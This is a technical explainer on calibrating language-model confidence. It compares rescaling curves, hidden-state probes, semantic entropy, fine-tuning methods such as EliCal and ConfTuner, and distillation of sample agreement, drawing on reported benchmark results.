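Let c be the raw confidence in an answer and y the outcome, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Two of the three common curves adjust the log-odds, logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)), and convert the result back into a probability with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

- Temperature scaling: ĉ = σ(logit(c) / T), with one fitted number, T > 0
- Platt scaling: ĉ = σ(a · logit(c) + b), with two fitted numbers
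- Isotonic regression: ĉ = f(c), where f is the non-decreasing step function that minimizes Σᵢ (f(cᵢ) − yᵢ)², as *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) defines it

This T is separate from the sampling temperature. At T = 2, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75, while 0.5 stays at 0.5. No value of T can move a confidence from one side of 0.5 to the other, but Platt scaling can through b. With a = 1 and b = −2.2, for example, 0.9 becomes 0.5.

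Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling was often the most effective fix for the neural networks they tested. It works less well on the confidence that small language models state. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) fitted temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression for eleven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each fit used 200 labelled questions from either ARC-Challenge (school science) or TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Gemma 3 1B got only 25.5% of the ARC questions right. Its ECE was 0.687 before rescaling, 0.262 with temperature scaling, 0.030 with Platt scaling and 0.028 with isotonic regression.

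Temperature scaling fails here because it cannot move a confidence from above 50% to below it. If a model's stated confidence is above 50% for every answer but fewer than half the answers are correct, its ECE after temperature scaling must exceed 0.5 minus its accuracy. For Gemma 3 1B, that lower bound is 0.245. In eight of Shen's 22 combinations of model and dataset, the fitted T reached the end of the search range.

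The choice of curve matters less for more accurate models, and temperature scaling had a lower ECE than Platt scaling in six of the 22 combinations. For Qwen2.5-14B on ARC, the raw ECE was already 0.023, and all three curves raised it slightly. With 200 labels, the standard error of an accuracy estimate is two to three percentage points, so a curve can't reliably correct a miscalibration smaller than that. Rescaling also improves the calibration of signals other than stated confidence. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), Platt scaling and isotonic regression both substantially reduced the ECE of token probability and P(True) on mathematics questions.

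### What a curve cannot add

AUROC depends only on the order of confidences within pairs of a right and a wrong answer. If the rescaling function g is strictly increasing, then g(s₁) > g(s₂) exactly when s₁ > s₂, so every pair keeps its order and AUROC stays the same. This applies to temperature scaling for every T, and to Platt scaling whenever the slope a is positive, as it was in all of Shen's fits. Isotonic regression can map different confidences to the same value. In Shen's data, it reduced the number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3 on average. The resulting ties can shift AUROC a little, and they leave fewer thresholds to choose from.

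Gemma 3 1B therefore had an AUROC of 0.516 both before and after Platt scaling. Since that is near chance, most of the fall in ECE must come from moving nearly all confidences close to the model's average accuracy. Across the 22 combinations, AUROC ranged from 0.468 to 0.655.

Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, express this limit as a formula. If τ is the rescaling curve and q(c) is the true share of right answers at raw confidence c, the expected Brier score is

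N + I + E[(τ(c) − q(c))²]

N is the randomness in outcomes that the available information can't predict. I is the variation in correctness that this information could predict but c doesn't reflect. Only the last term depends on the curve.

In their example, a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and gets 80% right, and all its errors come from confusing minutes with hours. Rescaling 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16 and brings ECE to zero. The remaining 0.16 consists entirely of I, because anyone who could recognize the affected questions could predict every error.

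### When accuracy changes

A fitted curve also depends on how often the model was right on the fitting questions. In every combination Shen tested, the model's median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00, while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best T was 0.97 on ARC, where the model got 88% right, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, where it got 69% right. The first value turns a stated 0.90 into 0.91, and the second turns it into 0.56. Using the ARC curve on TruthfulQA would therefore leave the model about as overconfident as it was without rescaling.

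Bayes' rule gives the size of the error in a simple case. For a model with accuracy A,

Pr(right | c) / Pr(wrong | c) = [Pr(c | right) / Pr(c | wrong)] × [A / (1 − A)]

Suppose that harder questions lower the accuracy A but leave the distributions of confidence among right answers and among wrong answers unchanged. If accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, the last factor, A/(1 − A), falls from 4 to 1. An answer that the old curve puts at 0.90 (odds of 9 to 1) then has true odds of 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 0.69. AUROC doesn't change, because it depends only on the two distributions. A developer can correct the curve by shifting Platt scaling's b, which requires only an estimate of the new accuracy. If the model also states its confidence differently on harder questions, this shift isn't enough.

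Dey and colleagues propose a way to refit the curve without labels for the new questions. They train a probe on the old labelled questions, use it to score answers to the new ones, and fit an isotonic curve from c to the probe's scores. The probe can be wrong about individual answers, because errors that average out among answers with the same c don't affect the curve. But if the probe is overconfident on average on the new questions, the curve will be too. A probe's scale can shift in this way. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe's ranking carried over to a set of mathematics problems, but its probabilities did not. Dey and colleagues therefore check the refitted curve against some labels from the new questions before using it.

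### How a probe works

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a hidden state, a vector of typically a few thousand numbers. A linear probe takes one such vector h and computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

This is logistic regression. Fitting chooses the weights w and the constant b that make the observed labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights, because there are often more weights than labels. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, used the following procedure:

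1. Collect one answer to each of 1,000 questions and have a language model mark it right or wrong.
2. Set aside 700 questions for training, 150 for choosing thresholds and 150 for testing.
3. Record the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins.
4. Fit a probe at each layer and keep the layer that does best in cross-validation on the training questions.

A probe that reads the hidden state this early lets a system decline a question without generating anything, but it gives every possible answer to that question the same score. Other probes read the tokens of the answer.

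### Probes that need no correctness labels

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen and colleagues, 2024) trains the same logistic regression to predict whether the model's semantic entropy on a question is high or low. A developer samples several answers to each training question, computes the entropy and splits the questions at a cut-off, which Phillips and colleagues set at the median. Nobody has to mark any answers, and the system doesn't need to sample once it is in use. However, the probe also learns semantic entropy's mistakes. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the entropy is zero, so the question enters the training data as an example of low risk.

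The labels can also come from the model itself. Srey, Wu and Luu (2025), in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, prompted Llama 3.1 8B to check a statement step by step and give a confidence. They then trained a small neural network to predict that confidence from the hidden state at the end of the check. To isolate the effect of the labels, they also trained the same network on the same hidden states with true labels. The table shows the percentage of statements each version classified correctly.

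| Dataset | Model's own confidence as label | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| True-False (simple facts) | 90.4 | 91.3 |
| HaluEval2 (ChatGPT responses) | 70.6 | 76.7 |
| HELM (continuations of Wikipedia articles) | 68.4 | 77.8 |

Using true labels added less than one point on simple facts but six and nine points on the harder sets. A model's confidence is a poor label for statements it judges badly.

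### Probes against sampling

Phillips and colleagues compared probes with semantic entropy from ten samples, using four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and MedicalQA contains medical exam questions rewritten to need a free-text answer. These are AUROC figures averaged over the four models:

| Method | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.826 | 0.760 | 0.702 |
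| Correctness probe | 0.801 | 0.721 | 0.659 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.610 |
| Token probability | 0.646 | 0.662 | 0.622 |
| Correctness probe combined with semantic entropy | 0.839 | 0.744 | 0.691 |

Semantic entropy was the best single method on all three datasets and used no labels. The correctness probe scored 0.025 to 0.043 lower but needed only one pass of the model. With 150 test questions per model and dataset, differences this small are not reliable for any one model. The ranking also varied between models. On TriviaQA, the probe scored higher than semantic entropy for Qwen3 4B (0.888 against 0.844) but lower for Llama 3.2 3B (0.813 against 0.884).

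Phillips and colleagues conclude that combining a probe with entropy scores consistently improves selective prediction. Their detailed results support this for weak signals such as token probability, where most of the improvement comes from the probe. Adding the probe to semantic entropy raised average AUROC on TriviaQA but lowered it on the other two datasets. The declines may have occurred because the combination was fitted on the same questions as the probe. A probe looks more accurate on its training questions than on new ones, so the combination may give it too much weight.

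They also tuned thresholds for target error rates from 5% to 30% and measured the average gap between the target and actual error rates. On TriviaQA the gap was 6.1 percentage points for the correctness probe and 8.4 for semantic entropy, but on BioASQ it was 21.5 for the probe and 10.9 for semantic entropy. So on TriviaQA, one method discriminated better and the other controlled the error rate better.

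A probe might be most useful for consistent errors, where agreement between sampled answers gives no information. For Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, many right and wrong answers had an entropy of zero, and the probe often gave the wrong ones a higher risk score. But *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports that its probe did not detect consistent errors, so this advantage may depend on the model or probe.

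Probes do better with more labels and a wider range of tasks. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, with tasks including question answering, summarization, code and tool use. They trained on 60% of each dataset and gave the sampling methods five samples per question. The table shows AUROC in percent, averaged over the datasets.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
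|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best correctness probe | 75.5 | 78.4 | 75.7 | 75.7 |
| Best training-free method | 69.3 | 73.2 | 71.8 | 70.6 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 63.5 | 77.8 | 62.2 | 69.2 |
| Semantic entropy | 62.1 | 60.3 | 58.8 | 58.4 |
| Verbalized confidence | 58.0 | 63.8 | 59.5 | 61.8 |

The best probe was either SAPLMA or MIND, both small neural networks that take hidden states as input. The original version of MIND generates its own labels, but in the benchmark it was trained on correctness labels. The best training-free method was P(True) on the two Qwen models, token probability on Llama 3.1 8B, and a version of SelfCheckGPT on Llama 3.2 3B. Someone who must choose a training-free method in advance would therefore often get worse results than the table shows.

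The probes' lead depended on the task. On tool use, the best correctness probe was 8 to 18 points ahead of the best training-free method, but on code it was behind for all four models. Access to hidden states does not guarantee a good detector. ICR Probe, which also trains on correctness labels but uses features based on changes between layers, averaged only 59 to 61. The benchmark uses the test data to choose the direction of each score, so no method can fall below 50, which slightly inflates the results of weak methods.

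The number of labels can reverse the ranking of trained and training-free methods. In a separate run to measure efficiency, Li and colleagues used at most 100 examples from each of four datasets, leaving no more than 60 for training. SAPLMA averaged 58.3, while SAR, a training-free method that weights sampled answers by similarity, averaged 84.8. In the full run on the same four datasets and model, SAPLMA averaged 72.5 and SAR 70.4. Since SAR requires no training, its 14-point change must come largely from the tiny test sets. The small run is therefore weak evidence for SAR, but SAPLMA's score would be expected to fall with so few labels.

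### Probes on long answers

Probes show their clearest advantage over sampling in long answers. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. Claude 4 Sonnet with web search labelled each entity as supported or not. A linear probe scored every token using activations from a layer near the end of the network, and each entity received the highest score among its tokens. They compared the probe with token entropy, perplexity (a measure based on token probability) and a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. The test prompts came from LongFact, which asks for detailed factual answers, and HealthBench, whose medical prompts were not in the training data.

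| Test set and model | Best training-free signal | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.760 | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
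| TriviaQA, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |

All figures are AUROC. The abstract's comparison of 0.90 with 0.71 uses the last column, where the researchers also trained LoRA adapters, small additions to the model's weights, so it counts as a trained method under the definitions used here. The right figure for a frozen model is the linear probe's 0.867, still far above semantic entropy's 0.714. A likely reason for this gap is that correct long answers, like good summaries, can differ in their details. On short answers from the 8B model, plain token entropy beat the linear probe.

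These labels are expensive and noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50. In a test with planted errors, the labelling procedure caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The same procedure labelled both the long-form training data and the test data, so some of a probe's lead over training-free signals may come from learning the procedure's biases, which those signals cannot do. Short questions provide cheaper labels, but probes trained only on them scored about 0.10 lower on LongFact than probes trained on long-form labels.

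### Simple and complex probes

Researchers have proposed many probes that are more elaborate. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tested whether the added complexity helps. They ran prepared true and false texts through three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and computed the average hidden state for each class. The difference between the two averages, which they call the mean shift, is a single direction in the space of hidden states.

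Scoring each text by its position along this direction alone gave an AUROC of 0.834. Removing the direction reduced detection to chance (0.499). Logistic regression on the full hidden state, with a strong penalty on large weights, reached 0.952, and none of twelve more complex designs did better. A neural network on the same layer scored within 0.002 of logistic regression. A method restricted to three directions did better than full logistic regression with 200 labels or fewer, but worse with 500 or more.

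These results all concern prepared texts, so the task differs from catching a model's own errors. In a small test with Qwen2.5-7B, the direction learned from prepared texts had an AUROC of 0.477 on the model's own answers, which shows that it does not transfer. A simple probe trained on a model's own answers can still work, as the linear probes of Phillips and colleagues and Obeso and colleagues did. Prepared texts also put training-free signals at a disadvantage. Perplexity scored only 0.533 in this study, but it measures how likely the model was to write a text, and the model had not written these.

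OpenHalDet uses models' own answers. The more elaborate PRISM and ICR Probe both had lower average scores than SAPLMA on all four main models. But SAPLMA is a small neural network, and the benchmark includes no plain logistic regression trained on correctness. A penalized logistic regression is a sensible first choice, though it is still unclear how often a more complex probe would beat it on a model's own answers.

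### When an add-on is enough

If a score already ranks answers well and only its scale is wrong, a Platt curve can make fine-tuning unnecessary. Fitting the curve requires only the scores and labelled questions similar to those the system will face, so it works even with a commercial model that returns nothing but text. When the score ranks answers poorly, a probe may recover the missing information, but the developer must be able to read hidden states while the system is in use, which in practice requires a model with open weights or one that the developer hosts.

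For detection alone, Obeso and colleagues got most of the gain over training-free signals without changing the model's weights. On long answers, a linear probe improved on the best training-free signal by 0.09 to 0.23 in AUROC, and training LoRA adapters on the same labels added another 0.03 to 0.04. Training adapters can also change what the model writes, although a penalty on such changes kept the 8B model's outputs almost the same at an AUROC of 0.890.

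The case for fine-tuning is stronger when the model must state its confidence in its own text, or when hidden states are available during development but not to the finished system. Fine-tuning can also change the model's answers, which a rescaling curve or a linear probe cannot do.

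## Fine-tuning on labels of right and wrong answers

Fine-tuning for confidence starts from the same graded answers as a probe, but it also changes the hidden states that the confidence comes from. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers and let the model answer each one.
2. Grade every answer as right or wrong.
3. Train the model, or LoRA adapters attached to it, to predict the grade from the question and the answer.
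4. In use, take the predicted probability of "right" as the confidence.

The answers in step 1 should come from the model itself. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the worked solutions supplied with GSM8K, which differ in style from the model's own, and accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. When the model was fine-tuned on solutions sampled from itself instead, accuracy rose to 94.6%.

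Grading also adds noise to the labels. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) compared automatic graders with human ones on multiple-choice exam questions with the answer options removed. When they graded by searching each response for the reference answer, the measured accuracy differed from the human-graded accuracy by 16.8 percentage points on average. The difference was 8.7 points with GPT-3.5, which they chose as their grader, and 4.5 with GPT-4.

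Nobody has to supply a target confidence, because right/wrong grades are enough. If an answer has probability η of being right and the model gives it confidence p, the expected squared error is

η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p² = (p − η)² + η(1 − η)

The expected loss is smallest when the predicted probability p equals the true probability η. Losses with this property are called proper scoring rules, and they also include cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. With enough varied data, a model trained on labels of 0 and 1 can therefore learn to output probabilities in between, such as 0.7.

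### Three ways to write the loss

The first study to train a language model to state calibrated confidence did not use individual grades. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, gave GPT-3 arithmetic questions of many types, such as adding numbers of a certain length. They measured its accuracy on each type and trained it to write that accuracy as a percentage after its answer:

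L = −ln P(accuracy on this type | question, answer)

The correct answer "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low confidence target because GPT-3 usually failed at two-digit multiplication. The method can teach a model which types of question are hard, but not which answers within a type are wrong.

After GPT-3 was fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples of addition and subtraction, its stated confidence had a better (lower) Brier score than the untrained model's token probability on questions with several right answers (0.220 against 0.374). On multiplication and division, token probability was better (0.104 against 0.155), and a constant confidence did as well as the trained model (0.153). With 50 labelled examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, GPT-3 was nearly as well calibrated as the fine-tuned model.

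Kapoor and colleagues used individual grades. They showed the model a question and its answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and trained LoRA adapters on the reply:

L = −ln P(grade | question, answer) + κ · D(original model, trained model)

D measures how far the trained model's token probabilities have moved from the original's, and κ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty mostly improved calibration. Adding it lowered average ECE from 0.299 to 0.108 and raised AUROC from 0.702 to 0.716.

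Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, train the number that the model writes. At the point where the confidence comes next, they read the probability qᵢ that the model assigns to each number i from 0 to N. They used N = 100 for Llama 3.1 8B and N = 9 for the other two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 8B. With y as the grade, the loss is

L = Σᵢ qᵢ (y − i/N)²

The expected loss is a weighted average of the errors of the individual numbers, so the model minimizes it by putting all its probability on the number i for which i/N is closest to η. With N = 100 and η = 0.667, that number is 67. A model that splits its probability equally between 47 and 87 has the right average, but its expected loss is about 0.04 higher. Each training question needs only one answer, and 2,000 questions produced most of the gain.

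Their experiments also tested whether the weights need to change. On Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over five datasets, the untrained model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.592 and an ECE of 0.277. A linear classifier on the frozen model reached 0.656 and 0.131, and full ConfTuner training reached 0.674 and 0.108. The classifier thus achieved 78% of the AUROC gain and 86% of the ECE gain. P(True), which uses no labels, had nearly the same AUROC as ConfTuner (0.669) but a much worse ECE (0.343), which Platt scaling can often fix. ConfTuner training also lowered accuracy from 36.2% to 33.2% on HotpotQA, the dataset used for training.

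### Early comparisons with prompting and sampling

Kapoor and colleagues fine-tuned six models: the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. They trained on about 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets and tested on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with and without the answer options.

Fine-tuning gave better calibration and discrimination than prompting. When questions came with answer options, a probe on the frozen model was enough to beat the untrained methods, but when they didn't, the researchers had to train adapters to get good results. Training on about 1,000 labels was enough to beat the simpler methods and worked almost as well as training on 20,000.

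Agreement among ten samples was well calibrated in this study but very poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, which is surprising given its AUROC of about 0.8 on trivia in other work. Kapoor and colleagues chose the sampling settings arbitrarily because searching for good ones would have taken too much computation. Their result shows that fine-tuning on 1,000 labels can beat one untuned version of sampling on small models that are now several generations old, but it is weaker evidence about sampling with well-chosen settings.

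To test what the training teaches, they kept the grades but replaced the model's answers in the training data with incorrect answer options, so that only the question could help predict the grade. This estimator still did about as well as a probe, though clearly worse than an estimator trained on the real answers. Much of the learned confidence therefore comes from recognizing hard questions.

A low ECE alone is easy to obtain from labels. In *Influences on LLM Calibration*, Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) trained BERT, a much smaller text model, on questions, answers and grades without changing the language model. They used at most 2,000 questions per dataset. In one comparison on Llama 3 70B with plain prompts, BERT's ECE was 0.066, compared with 0.458 for token probability. But BERT ranked answers worse, with an area under the curve of accuracy against coverage of 0.641, compared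 with 0.747 for token probability. With worked examples in the prompt, BERT was better on both measures. The study has no sampling baseline.

### Repairing calibration after preference training

Fine-tuning can also repair the token probabilities that preference training distorts. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, a model trained on such pairs may favour the first almost always. According to *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025), this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option, right or wrong.

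To fix this, they fine-tune the model on the correct option, with the loss −ln P(correct option | question). This requires an answer key but no grading of the model's own answers. They trained on 3,000 questions from three datasets and compared the result with temperature scaling. The table shows ECE on new questions from the same datasets and on ARC-Challenge, which was not in the training data.

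| Model | Same datasets: original | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning | ARC: original | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

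On the same datasets, fine-tuning beats temperature scaling by a large margin for one model and by 0.01 to 0.02 for the other three. On ARC, temperature scaling ties or wins for two of the four. Xiao and colleagues also report a version of ECE that covers the probabilities of all the options instead of only the chosen one, and by that measure temperature scaling was better for all four models on the same datasets. Temperature scaling thus achieves much of what fine-tuning does here by fitting a single number, although fine-tuning also raised accuracy by one to four points on those datasets.

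### EliCal and HonestyBench

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) is the largest comparison of labels with sampling. It introduces a benchmark, HonestyBench, and a training method, EliCal. The benchmark combines ten datasets of factual questions with free-text answers. Five supply about 568,000 training questions and 38,000 test questions, and the other five supply 33,000 questions for out-of-domain tests. The models are Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3 8B.

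For every question, the researchers generated one answer at temperature zero and sampled 20 more at temperature 1. A larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, judged whether each answer was correct. To measure sample agreement, it also judged whether each sample meant the same as the temperature-zero answer.

EliCal predicts confidence before the model answers. It adds LoRA adapters and a linear layer that turns the hidden state at the last token of the question into a score ĉ(q). Both stages of training minimize the squared error (ĉ(q) − c(q))², with different targets:

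- In the first stage, c(q) is the sample agreement, which needs no answer key. This stage uses all the training questions.
- In the second stage, c(q) is the share of the 20 samples that are correct. This stage can use as few as 1,000 questions.

The researchers compared EliCal with each of its stages alone and with six training-free scores. The table shows AUROC in percent for Qwen2.5 7B on the five datasets that supplied training questions. Questions in 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA require combining several facts, and those in ParaRel come from templates.

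| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 2Wiki-MultihopQA | ParaRel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ten examples in prompt | 68.8 | 62.4 | 70.5 | 73.2 | 71.5 | 68.9 |
| Sample agreement | 80.7 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 55.4 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Trained on agreement only | 77.9 | 86.2 | 77.3 | 54.4 | 62.1 | 71.2 |
| Trained on 1,000 labels only | 72.2 | 68.8 | 74.3 | 76.2 | 78.6 | 73.4 |
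| EliCal, agreement then 1,000 labels | 82.4 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 84.4 |
| EliCal, agreement then all labels | 85.2 | 89.1 | 86.1 | 84.2 | 88.9 | 86.5 |

On average, EliCal with 1,000 labels is 10.7 points ahead of sample agreement and only 2.1 points behind the version trained on all 568,000 labels. The gap between EliCal and sample agreement varies widely by dataset. On TriviaQA, sample agreement beats every trained method, including those that use all the labels. EliCal with 1,000 labels leads sample agreement by 1.7 points on Natural Questions, 4.4 on HotpotQA, 26.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 21.4 on ParaRel.

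These last two datasets account for 98% of the average lead. The averages are weighted by the number of test questions, a third of which come from 2WikiMultihopQA. An unweighted average of the five datasets still gives a lead of 10.3 points, so weighting is not the main cause of the lead. Without 2WikiMultihopQA and ParaRel, the weighted averages are 85.3 for sample agreement, 85.7 for EliCal with 1,000 labels and 87.5 with all labels.

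The other models show the same weakness on 2WikiMultihopQA. With Qwen2.5 14B, EliCal with 1,000 labels averages 83.3 and sample agreement averages 73.9. With Llama 3 8B, EliCal leads by only 2.1 points (79.5 against 77.4), because sample agreement does much better on ParaRel. Sample agreement on the Llama model even beats training on all the labels without the first stage on Natural Questions (80.5 against 79.0) and TriviaQA (90.4 against 86.0).

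The researchers used the test questions from these five datasets to choose which version of each trained model to keep. This gives the trained methods a small advantage, which matters for gaps of one or two points but can't explain gaps of 20.

### Why agreement fails on two of the datasets

Low accuracy does not explain the failure. Qwen2.5 7B gets 31.5% right on 2WikiMultihopQA and 33.4% on HotpotQA, yet agreement works well on HotpotQA.

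Consistent errors are a more likely cause. Many 2WikiMultihopQA questions compare two named things or need a yes or no answer, and many ParaRel templates ask for something like a person's native language. These questions have few plausible answers, so a model can easily give the same wrong one each time. Multiple-choice questions also restrict the answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's answers had an average agreement of 0.89, but this agreement had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with whether the majority answer was right.

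A mixture of question types can make this worse. Suppose half of a dataset asks which of two films is older. The model guesses with an agreement of 0.7 and is right half the time. The other half asks for a director's nationality, and the model always says "American" and is right 20% of the time. Agreement is higher on the type with lower accuracy, so the AUROC of agreement is 0.34. A method that only recognized the question type would score 0.66.

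Some of the results fit this explanation. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the probability of the whole answer had an AUROC of 41.7%, so answers to which the model gave a higher probability were more often wrong. Comparing the same 20 samples by shared words instead of meaning raised the AUROC of agreement from 55.4% to 67.8%, which suggests that the form of an answer is related to the type of question. EliCal's only input is the question, so it has to learn which questions the model tends to get wrong, which is easy when the questions follow templates. Measuring AUROC separately for each question type would test the explanation directly.

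### Would a better baseline narrow the gap?

Rescaling sample agreement with an increasing curve would not change the AUROCs in the table, even if each dataset had its own curve, because each AUROC is computed within one dataset and depends only on the order of the answers. Separate curves for each type of question could help, because they can move all the overconfident nationality answers below the film answers.

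Choosing a different training-free score for each dataset helps a good deal. For Qwen2.5 7B, stated confidence with ten examples in the prompt beats agreement on both 2WikiMultihopQA and ParaRel. Using stated confidence on those two datasets and agreement on the others gives an average of 80.2, which closes about 60% of the gap to EliCal with 1,000 labels. For Qwen2.5 14B, the best choice for each dataset gives 80.5, against EliCal's 83.3. These figures are slightly optimistic because the best scores were chosen on the test data, but a few hundred labels per dataset would be enough to detect differences of 9 and 18 points. Choosing by dataset doesn't improve the result for Llama 3 8B, because agreement is already the best training-free score on all five datasets.

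A stronger baseline would train a small classifier on sample agreement, stated confidence and the frozen model's hidden state, using the same 1,000 labels. The EliCal experiments include only part of this baseline, a version that trains just the linear layer, without adapters. It performed worse than the version with adapters, but it could not use sample agreement as an input at inference time.

### How many labels it takes

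For Qwen2.5 7B, training on 1,000 labelled questions alone does as well on average as agreement among 20 samples per question, but the results vary widely by dataset. Training beats agreement by 21 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and 16 on ParaRel, and is 14 points behind on the other three datasets combined. A random 1,000 training questions would include only about 300 from 2WikiMultihopQA and 240 from ParaRel, so a few hundred labels can be enough where agreement is close to chance.

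With Qwen2.5 7B, if the developer first trains on agreement, 1,000 labels are enough to match agreement on those three datasets. Going from 1,000 labels to 568,000 adds less than two points. With Llama 3 8B, even training on all the labels does not clearly beat agreement on Natural Questions, TriviaQA or HotpotQA. On ordinary factual questions like these, training therefore helps mainly by letting the finished system use one pass instead of 20 samples, rather than by ranking answers better.

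The figure of 1,000 also counts only questions with a reference answer. The second stage uses 20 graded samples for each question, or 20,000 grades, and the first stage uses about 11 million sampled answers. A developer who has 1,000 labels but cannot do that much sampling should expect a result closer to the 73.4 in the table than to the 84.4. Before training, it makes sense to use a few hundred of those labels to measure the AUROC of agreement for each type of question, because the case for fine-tuning is strong only where that AUROC is low.

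## Training a model to predict its own sampled agreement or probe score

EliCal's first stage, which trains a model to predict its own sample agreement, is a form of distillation. The developer runs a compute-intensive method, called the teacher, once on training questions, then trains a predictor that uses less compute, called the student, to reproduce the teacher's output. For confidence, the teacher can be agreement among samples or a probe on hidden states, and the student can be the language model itself or a small add-on. In use, the student needs only one pass. If the student is the language model and writes its confidence as text, it doesn't require access to hidden states at that point either.

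### What a student can gain over its teacher

The main attraction is the lower cost per question, but a student can also be better than the labels it learned from, because training averages out noise. Let s be the teacher's label for an answer and z the information that the student receives, such as the question or a hidden state. If training minimizes the squared error (f(z) − s)², the ideal student is

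f(z) = E[s | z]

which is the average label over all cases that look the same to the student. Suppose a model's true agreement is 0.7 on each of 1,000 similar questions. A label from ten samples has a standard error of 0.14, but the average of all 1,000 labels has one of only 0.005.

Errors that the labels share don't average out. If only half of those answers are right, the student will still report 0.7. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Unsupervised Confidence Calibration for Reasoning LLMs from a Single Generation*, distil agreement in this way, and in a revised version of the paper they express the limit as an inequality. With C as the student's confidence, S as the model's true agreement and Z as correctness (1 or 0),

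E|E[Z | C] − C| ≤ E|E[S | C] − C| + E|E[Z − S | C]|

The left side is the calibration error for correctness. The first term on the right is the calibration error for agreement, which training can reduce. The last term is the gap between correctness and agreement at each level of confidence, and more unlabelled data does not reduce it.

The same analysis shows that the labels need only two sampled answers per question. Let B be 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Given the first answer, the expected value of B is S, so a predictor that is calibrated for B is also calibrated for S. A developer can therefore use the remaining samples for more questions.

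With some labels, a developer can also correct the target scores before training the model to predict them. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) proposes sampling answers, grouping them by meaning, correcting the group frequencies using held-out data and then training the model to state the corrected values. A correction based only on frequency still can't distinguish a wrong answer the model gives consistently from a correct one it gives just as often.

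### A small predictor fitted to agreement

Zollo and colleagues worked with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They sampled 100 responses per question and kept one that gave the most common answer. As the student, they added a linear model that predicts agreement among the samples from the hidden state at the end of the kept response, followed by an isotonic curve. They used 400 questions without right/wrong labels for each fit and tested it on another 600.

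The table shows average results for nine models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on two mathematics datasets, and for six of those models on three question-answering datasets. This version of ECE is the square root of the average squared gap, so large gaps count for more.

| Method | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: Brier | Question answering: ECE | Question answering: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
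| Token probability | 0.116 | 0.128 | 0.315 | 0.315 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.165 | 0.150 | 0.421 | 0.410 |
| Agreement, 100 samples | 0.078 | 0.083 | 0.118 | 0.194 |
| Student, one response | 0.075 | 0.102 | 0.097 | 0.208 |
| Token probability with Platt scaling, fitted to labels | 0.058 | 0.110 | 0.073 | 0.211 |

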